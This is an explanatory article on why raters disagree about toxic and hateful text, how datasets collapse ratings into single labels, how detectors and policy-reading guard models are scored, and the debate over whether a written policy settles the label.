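# Subjectivity in toxicity detection and why standard benchmarks rarely test for it

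## How toxicity detectors are labelled and scored

Toxicity detection is the automatic sorting of text by whether it is rude, abusive or hateful. News sites and social networks use detectors in their comment sections to remove posts or pass them to human moderators. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, note that detectors are also used to filter the text that language models learn from and to check what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. A detector learns from texts that people have labelled, and its developers test it on other labelled texts. Readers often disagree about whether a text is toxic, but most datasets give each text a single label, and a detector scores well by reproducing that label.

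### What counts as toxic

In an influential 2018 definition, Lucas Dixon and colleagues described toxic speech as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion". This defines toxicity by its likely effect. Hate speech is abuse aimed at people because of a group they belong to, such as a race, a religion or a gender, so a sneer at one person's spelling can be toxic without being hate speech. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) also distinguishes hate speech from personal attacks, which target an individual and need not concern that person's identity.

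Definitions of hate speech also differ. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) compares many of them. Ona de Gibert and colleagues count any communication that disparages a group for its race, colour, sexual orientation or some "other characteristic", which leaves the list open. Röttger and colleagues require abuse of a "protected group", or of its members for belonging to it. Datasets also differ in how they treat profanity. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, labels swearing as "abuse" and reserves "neutral" for text with no bad language, so it would count a friendly comment containing a swear word as abuse, while Dixon's definition could easily count the same comment as non-toxic.

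*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) groups hate-speech definitions by whether they focus on the speaker's intention, the content and form of the text, or the effect on the victim. A dataset's creators have to choose between these, and many don't state their choice. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text in 36 languages and found that 23 (17%) report no definition, 71 (53%) use a borrowed one and 41 (30%) use their own. Berezin and colleagues point out that the same sentence can therefore be lawful, break a platform's rules, and be labelled toxic in one dataset and harmless in another, even if everyone applies their own definition consistently.

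### From ten ratings to one label

The Wikipedia toxicity data is an example of how comments are labelled. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, gathered comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and each other. The *Wikipedia Talk Labels* release contains more than 100,000 of these comments. Ten paid workers on the website CrowdFlower rated each one. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the quality checks for a sister dataset on personal attacks. Raters had to pass a ten-question test before they started. The team then hid more test questions among the real ones and removed anyone who scored below 70% on test questions.

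*Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the scale that the toxicity raters saw, and the table gives a shortened version. The last column shows the ratings of one comment, which *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (Balayn and Bozzon, 2019) prints as an example of disagreement. In the comment, the writer says that a man they had asked a question "pretty much told me to stick my head in a bucket of lava".

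| Rating | What the rater read | Raters who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| −2, very toxic | very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful; very likely to make you leave a discussion | 0 |
| −1, toxic | rude, disrespectful or unreasonable; somewhat likely to make you leave | 6 |
| 0, neither | (no description) | 3 |
| 1, healthy | reasonable, civil or polite; somewhat likely to make you want to continue | 1 |
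| 2, very healthy | very polite, thoughtful or helpful; very likely to make you want to continue | 0 |

The scale is about "you". Dixon's definition is about "someone", and a thick-skinned rater could honestly answer the two questions differently.

A detector that sorts comments into two classes needs a yes-or-no label for each comment, so developers usually merge the grades. The two toxic grades become "toxic", the other three become "not toxic", and the comment gets the label that more raters chose. Six of the ten raters found the lava comment toxic, so its gold label, the single label treated as correct, is "toxic". Jigsaw later released Wikipedia comments for a public competition. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, each label in that version is 1 if the majority of raters assigned the attribute and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, the lava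 comment gets a 1, the same label as a comment that all ten raters found very toxic.

The majority label omits the vote count, so it doesn't show that this was a close call. It also omits the difference between the three raters who were neutral and the one who thought the comment healthy. A soft label, which gives the share of raters behind each answer, would at least record 0.6 and 0.4, but it wouldn't identify the raters. Only the individual ratings show whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted. Most raters are outvoted sometimes. After removing likely spammers from the Wikipedia data, Balayn and Bozzon found that only 10.5% of raters always agreed with the majority.

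Merging classes can by itself determine the label. "Shush sweetie, the adults are talking", another of Balayn and Bozzon's examples, received five ratings of toxic, three of neither and two of healthy. If "neither" and "healthy" are merged, the vote is tied at five each, and the competition's rule makes the label "not toxic" because there is no majority. If the three classes are kept separate, the same ratings make the label "toxic".

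Ten raters is more than is usual in the field. Among the datasets where each text goes to only some of the raters, Wang and colleagues found that most assign two per text. To turn several ratings into one label, 48 of the 135 datasets use a simple majority, 27 use additional raters, and another eight use meetings to resolve the differences. Nine exclude the texts on which raters disagreed, which makes the test set easier than the texts a moderator faces.

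### Scoring a detector against the gold label

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the detector and the gold label agree. It is a misleading score for toxicity detectors because toxic comments are scarce. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) counts 15,362 toxic comments and 144,324 normal ones in the Wikipedia data, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time.

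Researchers therefore count the two kinds of error separately, in what they call a confusion table. Here is one with invented figures, for a detector tested on 1,000 comments of which 100 are toxic by the gold label:

| | Gold label: toxic | Gold label: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 80 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false positives, FP) |
| Detector lets it pass | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 860 (true negatives, TN) |

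Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic by the gold label. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the detector flags. F1, their harmonic mean, stays low unless both are fairly high.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 120 ≈ 0.67

Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73

Precision depends heavily on how common toxic texts are in the test set. Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in 0.9% of randomly chosen talk-page comments, but in 16.9% of comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for such attacks. They mixed the two samples to get enough attacks to train their program. If the detector in the table were used on a site where 1% of comments are toxic, and it still caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the rest, it would catch 8 toxic comments and raise 44 false alarms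 in every 1,000 comments. Its precision would fall from 0.67 to about 0.15.

Most detectors produce a score, and whoever deploys them picks the threshold above which a comment gets flagged. Precision, recall and F1 all change with that threshold. ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold) does without one. It equals the chance that a random toxic text gets a higher score than a random non-toxic text, with ties counting half:

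ROC-AUC = P(score of toxic text > score of non-toxic text) + ½ P(scores equal)

A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every toxic text above every harmless text gets 1. The best model in *Ex Machina* reached 0.966.

That model was trained on soft labels. The same kind of model trained on majority labels scored a ROC-AUC of 0.959, so training on the raters' split helped a little even in predicting the majority view. The gain was much larger in the rank correlation between the model's score and the share of raters who saw an attack, which rose from 0.59 to 0.68.

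All of these formulas use the gold label, including precision and recall, the two that papers on toxicity mostly report. If a detector lets the lava comment pass, it agrees with four of the ten raters, but the result still counts as a false negative. Missing a comment that all ten raters labelled toxic would lower the score by the same amount.

### Measuring how far raters agree

Raw agreement between raters has the same weakness as accuracy: when nine texts in ten are harmless, two people clicking "not toxic" without reading will agree all day. Agreement coefficients correct for this. Krippendorff's alpha, which its inventor sets out in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, suits crowdsourced data because it copes with different raters seeing different texts. Its general form is

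α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement to expect by chance. To find Dₒ for a yes-or-no label, take all pairs of ratings of the same text and count how many differ. Ten raters make 45 pairs; on the lava comment, with grades merged, 6 × 4 = 24 of them differ, against none on a unanimous comment. Dₑ is what random pairing across the whole dataset would give. If one rating in ten is "toxic", two random ratings differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

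Alpha is 1 when raters never differ, 0 when they differ as often as expected by chance, and negative when they differ more often than that. At 0.5, they differ half as often as expected by chance. In the example, this means that Dₒ is 0.09, so raters agree on 91% of pairs, but alpha is only 0.5 because they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, also used in toxicity papers, make the same kind of correction for chance.

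Annotator agreement on toxicity data is usually around or below the middle of the scale. Wulczyn and colleagues report 0.45 for personal attacks, and Binns and colleagues report 0.47 among women and 0.49 among men for Wikipedia toxicity. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.14 for the toxicity ratings in a large set of news-site comments from 2017. Agreement is higher in some datasets, such as *OMANISHA*, a dataset of misogynistic text in Bengali, where it averages 0.75.

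Rules of thumb differ on whether an agreement score of 0.45 is good enough. On the scale that Dutta and colleagues use, anything from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement. Under a stricter convention, values below 0.67 are too low for reliable conclusions, and scores should reach 0.80. *Agreement Between Novice Visual Assessment and Classifications Derived from Markerless Motion Capture*, a study of how well untrained observers judge people standing up from a chair, cites those stricter cut-offs but warns that they need care when one category dominates, which applies here too. Both conventions treat disagreement as a defect in the data, and alpha does not show where the disagreement came from.

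### Where disagreement comes from

Aroyo and Welty had asked crowds of workers which medical relation a sentence expressed, and found that workers agreed on clear sentences but split on vague ones. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), they explained this disagreement with an old diagram from the study of meaning, a triangle whose corners are a sign, the thing it refers to and the person interpreting it. A problem at any corner shows up as disagreement. Later papers have adapted the corners to labelling, and for toxicity they are the text, the task instructions and the reader.

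Balayn and Bozzon's examples can be sorted this way. The "Shush sweetie" comment is a problem of text, since nobody can tell who is talking to whom. Three raters called a comment toxic, and six called it healthy, when it described the transition between two paragraphs as "horrible" and then explained why. The instructions are at fault in this case because they do not cover useful criticism in harsh words. Balayn and Bozzon attribute the disagreement over the lava comment to the reader, but this is doubtful. The writer is repeating someone else's insult, and the toxicity scale lacks the separate box that the personal-attack dataset had for attacks "being reported or quoted". Some of the six raters who called the comment toxic may have been rating the man whose insult it repeats. Six raters also called "What the hell is wrong with this thing?" toxic, and Balayn and Bozzon name two possible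 causes without choosing between them.

The sources of disagreement also affect one another. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018), a method for judging crowdsourced labels that grew out of Aroyo and Welty's work, gives a rater's disagreements less weight when the text was unclear, because otherwise careful raters who happened to get difficult texts would look careless. Disagreement that comes from the raters themselves can reflect inattention or random clicking as well as considered opinion, and these look the same in a table of votes.

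*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of text that divide raters. An ambiguous text lacks information needed to judge it. For example, "I will take this bitch out" may be a threat to a woman or a plan to walk the dog. A polyphonic text is clear but open to several valid judgments. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers are a group that hate speech can target. A text can also be both ambiguous and polyphonic. "Wow, they are such a great community" may or may not be sarcastic, and if it is, raters may disagree about whether it is serious enough to matter.

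The two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. Showing raters the rest of the conversation should help them agree on the dog example, but it would not help with the sentence about boomers. A more exact definition might help there. De Gibert's open list could include age, while Röttger's wording depends on whether an age group is protected, so a rule that specified whether age counts would produce a single label for the sentence. Raters who thought the rule was mistaken would still disagree with the label.

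## The case that each text has one correct label

The traditional view of toxicity labelling is that every text has a correct label, which raters sometimes miss. Disagreement is then measurement error, as when two thermometers in the same pan of water give different readings. On this view, developers should prevent the errors they can and correct the rest statistically.

Raters make errors. They get tired, misread, and don't always give the same text the same label twice. Some cheat. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $7 to answer questions about 26 social-media comments. Workers who said that a comment wasn't about any group, such as a race or a religion, skipped most of the questions on it. Every batch included six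 comments that definitely were about a group, yet one cluster of workers reported only one such comment in 26. Whatever their reasons, this was a quick way to earn $7, and few people would defend their answers as a minority viewpoint. After this and other checks, the team discarded 31.6% of its 11,143 raters.

In measurement theory, a measure also has to be reliable before it can be valid. If a comment's label changes with the person who rates it, the label can't be an accurate record of something in the comment. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) argue in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* that a detector can't learn the characteristics of hate speech from erratic labels, and that agreement between raters limits how well anyone can expect it to score.

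A platform also has to decide whether to remove a post when raters disagree, as they did when six in ten found the lava comment toxic. This is a good reason to want one decision per post, but a decision doesn't require a true label. A site could remove every post that at least a third of readers find toxic without believing that the other readers are mistaken. It could also write a policy and ask raters to apply it, and their labels could then be right or wrong under that policy. The argument from error requires more, because it assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes.

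### Estimating the raters' errors and the true labels together

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Weighting them differently is difficult because identifying the careless raters requires the true labels, which can't be found without knowing who was careless. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way around this problem that statisticians still use. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes its two parts, a hidden true label for each text and a table of error rates for each rater. With a yes-or-no label, the table needs only two numbers: *a*, the chance that the rater calls a toxic text toxic, and *b*, the chance that the rater calls a harmless text toxic.

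1. Give each text a provisional probability of being toxic, usually the share of its raters who called it toxic.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to calculate *a* and *b* for each rater and *p*, the overall share of toxic texts.
3. Treat the results of step 2 as correct, and recalculate each text's probability with Bayes' rule:

   P(toxic | labels) = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

A is the chance of getting exactly these labels if the text is toxic, found by multiplying the raters' individual chances. B is the corresponding chance if the text is harmless. The procedure repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

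In this invented example, four raters label five texts as toxic (T) or not toxic (N). The columns on the right give the probability that each text is toxic.

| Text | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dee | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | N | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 2 | T | T | N | T | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 3 | N | N | N | T | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
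| 4 | N | N | T | N | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | T | T | N | N | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2.5, so the provisional count is 2.5 toxic texts and 2.5 harmless ones, and *p* is 0.5. Ana called texts 1, 2 and 5 toxic. Their probabilities add up to 2.0, so her *a* is 2.0/2.5 = 0.8. The remaining 1.0 of her three toxic labels counts as false alarms, so her *b* is 1.0/2.5 = 0.4. Ben's numbers are the same. For Cem and Dee, *a* and *b* are both 0.4, so they flag harmless texts as readily as toxic ones. Their labels therefore carry no information and cancel out of the formula. The probability that text 5 is toxic is then 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.80. The majority rule from the Wikipedia competition would have labelled text 5 "not toxic" because the vote was tied two to two.

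The calculation treats Ana and Ben as reliable only because they agree with each other. This is reasonable if the others were clicking carelessly, but the calculation works the same way when raters hold considered opinions. Suppose three raters share one idea of toxicity and two share another. Both groups flag the first of four texts, only the three flag the second, only the two flag the third, and nobody flags the fourth. The calculation ends with the labels of the three. It gives each of the other two an *a* and a *b* of 0.5, the values for someone tossing a coin, although they never disagreed with each other.

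*Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) states that the method also assumes a rater is equally likely to mislabel every text of a given class. That is hard to believe when a dataset contains both death threats and sarcasm. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) proved that the method's error rate is exponentially small when its assumptions hold. They also warn that it is sensitive to wrong assumptions, while majority voting is robust to them. The method is still used where labels are less contentious. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to two language models that sorted code comments, with 400 human labels as the starting point.

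### Errors that a group shares

Dawid and Skene assume that raters err independently of one another. In the Wikipedia data, however, raters' habits vary with their backgrounds. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022) report that native speakers of English called 16.9% of comments toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%, counting only comments that both groups had rated. On comments that both women and men had rated, women called 16.4% toxic and men 12.1%.

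Their method, GroupAnno, treats such gaps as biases to estimate and correct. It splits each rater's chance of recognising a toxic text into parts:

rater's chance = average for all raters + effect of each group the rater belongs to + the rater's own deviation

A second equation of the same form covers harmless texts. The rest follows the Dawid-Skene loop, except that a text classifier trained at the same time supplies a separate *p* for each text based on its wording. The group effects help most when a person has rated only a few texts, because they provide a first guess about that person's rating habits.

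On simulated data, where the true labels were known, majority voting recovered 73% of them and GroupAnno recovered 92%. A method that modelled only individual raters reached 91%, so modelling groups added little. On Wikipedia toxicity data, detectors trained on GroupAnno's corrected labels had an F1 of 0.962, compared with 0.951 for detectors trained on majority-vote labels. But Wikipedia comments come without true labels, so the team tested only on comments where more than 80% of raters agreed and took the majority's answer as the truth. The result therefore doesn't show whether GroupAnno finds the right answer when raters are split, which is when a correction would matter.

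Another test used sentences from meetings, which five raters had sorted by whether the speaker was exchanging information. The raters then discussed some of the sentences until they agreed on a label. GroupAnno matched the agreed labels 82.5% of the time, and majority voting matched them 78.6% of the time. This is better evidence that the method can recover a correct label, but people can agree more easily on whether a speaker is exchanging information than on whether a sentence is offensive.

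### Whether knowledge or a definition helps

If disagreement is mostly error, people who know more should label better. In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared labels from CrowdFlower workers with labels from feminist and anti-racism activists, whom Waseem counted as experts. The workers were more likely than the activists to call a text hate speech, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels outperformed those trained on the workers'. This fits the view that disagreement is mostly error, but activists differ from other people in outlook as well as knowledge, and labels that consistently follow a shared outlook would also be easier for a classifier to learn.

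Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, found a similar pattern in Wikipedia's personal-attack data. They trained classifiers on labels that different groups had given to the same comments. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' labels with an F1 of 0.818, compared with 0.786 for classifiers trained on non-native speakers' own labels. This would make sense if both groups had much the same idea of an attack and non-native speakers missed more of them. But the same reasoning would make people whose education ended at or before high school better judges of attacks than people with more education, because classifiers trained on their labels also did better on both groups' test sets. It is hard to see why schooling would make raters worse at this. The agreement figures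 are also inconclusive. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.45 and 0.51 within groups and 0.48 in mixed ones, so sorting raters by background did not uncover groups that largely agreed.

Ross and colleagues tested whether a definition would help people agree on what counts as hate speech. They collected 541 German tweets about the refugee crisis, and two of the six researchers labelled each one. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.38, even though all six knew the published definitions. They then showed 20 of the tweets to 56 internet users. Twenty-five of the users, chosen at random, saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. All 56 judged whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated how offensive it was from 1 to 6.

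Across the three questions and two groups, alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and it was not consistently higher with the definition. But raters who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for the others, and they gave different answers to the hate-speech and ban questions in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues concluded that raters need more detailed instructions. The definition was only one paragraph from Twitter, so the study is a weak test of whether a long rulebook could raise agreement.

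The most encouraging result for the error view came from comparing group averages. For each tweet, Ross and colleagues calculated the share of people in each of two groups who called it hate speech, and the shares correlated at 0.895. Although individuals hardly agreed with each other, the two groups ranked the tweets in nearly the same order. This would happen if each person saw the same underlying quality through a lot of noise. But a population with a stable split of opinion would produce the same correlation, because two random samples from it would split in similar proportions on each tweet.

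### Separating the comment from the rater

Kennedy and colleagues keep the idea of an underlying quality but replace the yes-or-no label with a scale that runs from supportive speech about a group, through neutral comments, to calls for genocide. The scale is based on ten questions about each comment, including whether it is disrespectful, whether it dehumanises the group and whether it calls for killing. About 10,000 American raters answered them for 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, with four raters to a typical comment. All raters also saw some comments from a common reference set. These overlaps link all the raters, so the team could compare the habits of people who had rated almost entirely different comments.

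The statistics come from examinations. In 1960 Georg Rasch published a model that separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions, and in the 1980s Linacre added a term for the examiner. Here the comment takes the place of the pupil:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater picks answer *k* to a question, where higher answers are more hateful, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the answer one step below. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, λ the strictness of the rater and τₖ the difficulty of the step from *k*−1 to *k*. A question is difficult if few comments receive a hateful answer to it. The question about genocide has a difficulty of 3.11, and the one about negative sentiment −2.62. A strict rater is less likely to give hateful ratings.

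If a comment has θ = 1.5, a question has δ = 0.5 and a step has τ = 0, the right-hand side is 2 for a rater with λ = −1. The odds that this rater chooses the higher of the two answers are then e² ≈ 7.4, a probability of 88%. For a rater with λ = 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the probability is 50%. These two people will often answer differently, and the model can explain this without treating either as wrong about the comment. It requires each rater to be consistent but no longer requires raters to agree with one another.

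A vote doesn't adjust for who the raters were, but the Rasch score does. If four raters who are strict about what counts as hate speech get a comment, it may pass a vote, while four lenient ones would have flagged it. The Rasch score also records degree, so a platform could hide comments above one score and remove those above a higher one. Kennedy and colleagues also asked raters directly whether each comment was hate speech, and the raters' agreement on that question accounted for only 36% of the variation in the score. They put the reliability of the comment scores at 0.94, which means the scores separate comments precisely if the model is right. This reliability is a different quantity from the agreement coefficients above.

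### When groups rank the same texts differently

Subtracting a rater's strictness moves all of that rater's judgments up or down together, so it can't change their order. Suppose one group of readers puts comment X at 2 on the scale and comment Y at 1, while an equally large group puts X at 1 and Y at 2. The model would place both comments near 1.5 and give both groups the same strictness. The comments would appear equally hateful and the groups would appear to agree, although every reader thought one comment was clearly worse than the other.

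Rater quality checks can hide such cases. Kennedy and colleagues dropped raters whose answers were much more erratic than the model predicted. People who click at random fail that check, but a thoughtful person who consistently ranks comments in an unusual order could fail it too. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) explain the reason in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*: researchers who use Rasch measurement gather data that fit the model instead of choosing a model to suit the data.

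Defenders can reply that the assumption is testable. Exam boards routinely check whether a question is harder for one group of pupils than for another group of equal ability, and Kennedy and colleagues proposed the same kind of check for their ten questions and their raters. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) ran one version in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*. They estimated the strictness of each of 4,276 raters twice, once on comments about Black people and once on comments about white people.

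The median Black rater's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high for a comment about Black people as for an equally hateful comment about white people. For the median white rater, the figure was 0.97. The two medians are 0.38 apart on the model's scale, slightly more than the 0.33 between Kennedy and colleagues' sample comments for "hostility" and "dehumanization", two neighbouring levels of hate speech. A gap this size would reverse the order of comments that are close together, but it wouldn't make a call for genocide look milder than an insult. Raters within each group varied widely, though, and most individual raters' leanings were not statistically significant, as expected when each person rated so few comments.

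*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that its hate-speech questions failed a related check, "strict invariance" across age groups or personality types, meaning that these groups had different patterns of answers. A questionnaire can fail this demanding standard merely because one group answers more erratically, so the failure doesn't establish that the groups would rank texts differently.

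Researchers who find a difference between groups must still decide what to do about it. They can add a correction and keep a single score, or they can give up the single scale. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) takes the second approach, fitting a separate Rasch model for each of eight targeted groups and assuming no true labels. Sachdeva and colleagues also doubt that hate speech has a ground truth, and avoid the word "bias" for that reason. Yet they recommend working with white raters, where necessary, until they are as sensitive as minority raters, who know more about such abuse from experience. That would restore a common standard, but choosing it requires a judgment about whose experience counts, because the equations would work just as well with white raters' answers as the baseline.

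## The case that a written policy settles the label

A statistical model can adjust for differences in raters' standards, but it can't determine which standard to apply. On the policy view, the service's operator chooses the standard, writes it down as a rule and tests the detector against it. A text therefore has no correct label until there is a policy. Once the policy specifies whether age groups are protected, a rater who mislabels "I hate boomers" has made a mistake, regardless of the rater's own opinion of boomers.

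Large platforms already moderate by written rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted the words in four platforms' policies. The shortest, from the social network Bluesky, had 3,014 words, and the longest, from Meta, had 26,298.

### Asking raters for a ruling or for an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing raters. In prescriptive labelling, raters must apply a written rule whatever their own opinion, while in descriptive labelling they give their opinion. The terms come partly from linguistics, where descriptive grammar is a record of how people speak and prescriptive grammar is a set of rules for how they should.

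A company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive data, because a detector trained on it can learn to apply one standard. A researcher who wants to know how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive data, and would lose much of its value by taking a majority vote. When two raters applying the same rule disagree, either one of them misapplied it or the rule is unclear, and the dataset's creators can fix both problems. Disagreement in descriptive data may not need fixing, because the raters are giving their own opinions.

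Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets of abusive text and could not assign two of them to either type. Raters for one of the two had a list of criteria for hate speech, but the criteria included using a "problematic" hashtag, which each rater had to interpret. The Wikipedia toxicity scale has a related problem because raters give their own reactions, yet developers treat the majority's answer as authoritative.

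### What detailed guidelines do to agreement

To compare the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 adults in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly divided them into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Röttger and colleagues took the tweets from a dataset by Thomas Davidson and colleagues, choosing only contested ones, on which the three original raters had split two to one. The majority had labelled half of the 200 hateful.

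| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Ignore what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Ignore your own feelings; follow detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

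Asking about "criteria" and adding a short definition did not raise agreement in the control group. Its members also tended to split on the same tweets as the descriptive group, which suggests that they fell back on their own opinions. Ross and colleagues similarly found that one paragraph from Twitter's rules hardly helped. They left open whether a long rulebook would help, and this study shows that it can help a great deal. However, the control group's printed prompt lacks the instruction to ignore one's feelings, so that instruction may explain part of the difference.

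Kappa measures how much raters agree with one another. It would be just as high if all 20 had misread the guidelines in the same way, so someone who knows what the guidelines mean also needs to check the labels in a prescriptive dataset.

### Detectors that read the policy

A traditional detector infers the policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new labels and more training. Some guard models, which are language models that classify text as allowed or not allowed, now take the policy as an input along with the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which accept any policy an operator supplies, write out their reasoning, and give a verdict. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

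OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from an internal test and two public ones. In the internal test, the model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected label under every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a much larger general model. This scoring is strict because a model that was right 90% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score only 59%. OpenAI calls the expected labels a "golden set" but doesn't explain who made them.

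The larger model's F1 was 0.829 on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and 0.793 on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot. For ToxicChat, OpenAI wrote a short prompt based on its own policies, so the model could follow the prompt correctly and still lose points wherever those policies differ from the standard used to label ToxicChat. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reasons from the policy.

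A model can also appear to follow a policy while relying on a general sense of what is offensive. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent this by training a small model on contradictory policies. The same text appeared with opposite labels, for example under a broad policy that banned subtle slights and a narrow one that banned only violent threats. The model could get both labels right only by using the policy. On texts and policies kept out of training, its F1 was 0.91 for hate speech, 0.90 for toxicity, which the team defined as incivility towards other people in the conversation, and 0.73 for harassment.

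The method depends on policies that different readers would apply in nearly the same way, and Chakrabarti and colleagues set the threshold at an F1 of 0.9 between readers. But they tested this mostly with software. A language model reworded each policy, and a labelling tool built on GPT-4 applied both versions to the same texts. People reviewed the texts that received different labels and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched closely enough. If the tool misapplied both versions in the same way, this comparison would not reveal the error.

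Other models respond less to a change of policy. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small general-purpose models to decide which of 500 tweets to remove, without giving them a policy. They then gave each model a more lenient policy for the tweets it had removed and a stricter one for the tweets it had allowed. The models changed 48% to 73% of their decisions, depending on the model and policy. Barreto and colleagues treat the unchanged decisions as resistance to the policy, but some were probably correct, because the lenient policy still prohibited explicit dehumanisation and the strict one still allowed harmless tweets.

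Majumdar and colleagues provide clearer evidence from Bluesky. On randomly chosen posts, Meta's guard model Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 with its built-in categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general model on which Meta based it reached 0.44 with the same policy. Training on one fixed set of rules seems to have made Llama Guard worse at applying another.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" category

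An operator can also adjust a detector without writing a policy. The models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sort text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", a category for content whose harmfulness may depend on context or application. The operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The label "controversial" comes from disagreement between models, although the name suggests disagreement between people. The team split its training data into halves and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one flagged borderline text more readily. Each pair then labelled the other half, and any text on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". A joke that divides readers would still be labelled "safe" if both models classified it as safe.

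The Qwen Team compared Qwen3Guard with other guard models on public test sets, each labelled under its own policy. On English chatbot prompts, the largest model's F1 on ToxicChat was 0.689 in strict mode and 0.828 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has a stricter standard, its F1 was 0.914 in strict mode and 0.760 in loose mode. Neither mode was better on both datasets, which supports the view that a written policy settles the label.

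It also makes the headline result look better than an operator should expect. The reported average of 0.900 over seven test sets uses whichever mode scored higher on each set. Using one mode throughout gives 0.862 for strict and 0.863 for loose, slightly below the 0.870 of a rival model, PolyGuard. An operator can choose the mode, but only before seeing the correct answers.

### Cases that the rule leaves open

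Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that no policy covers every case and point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

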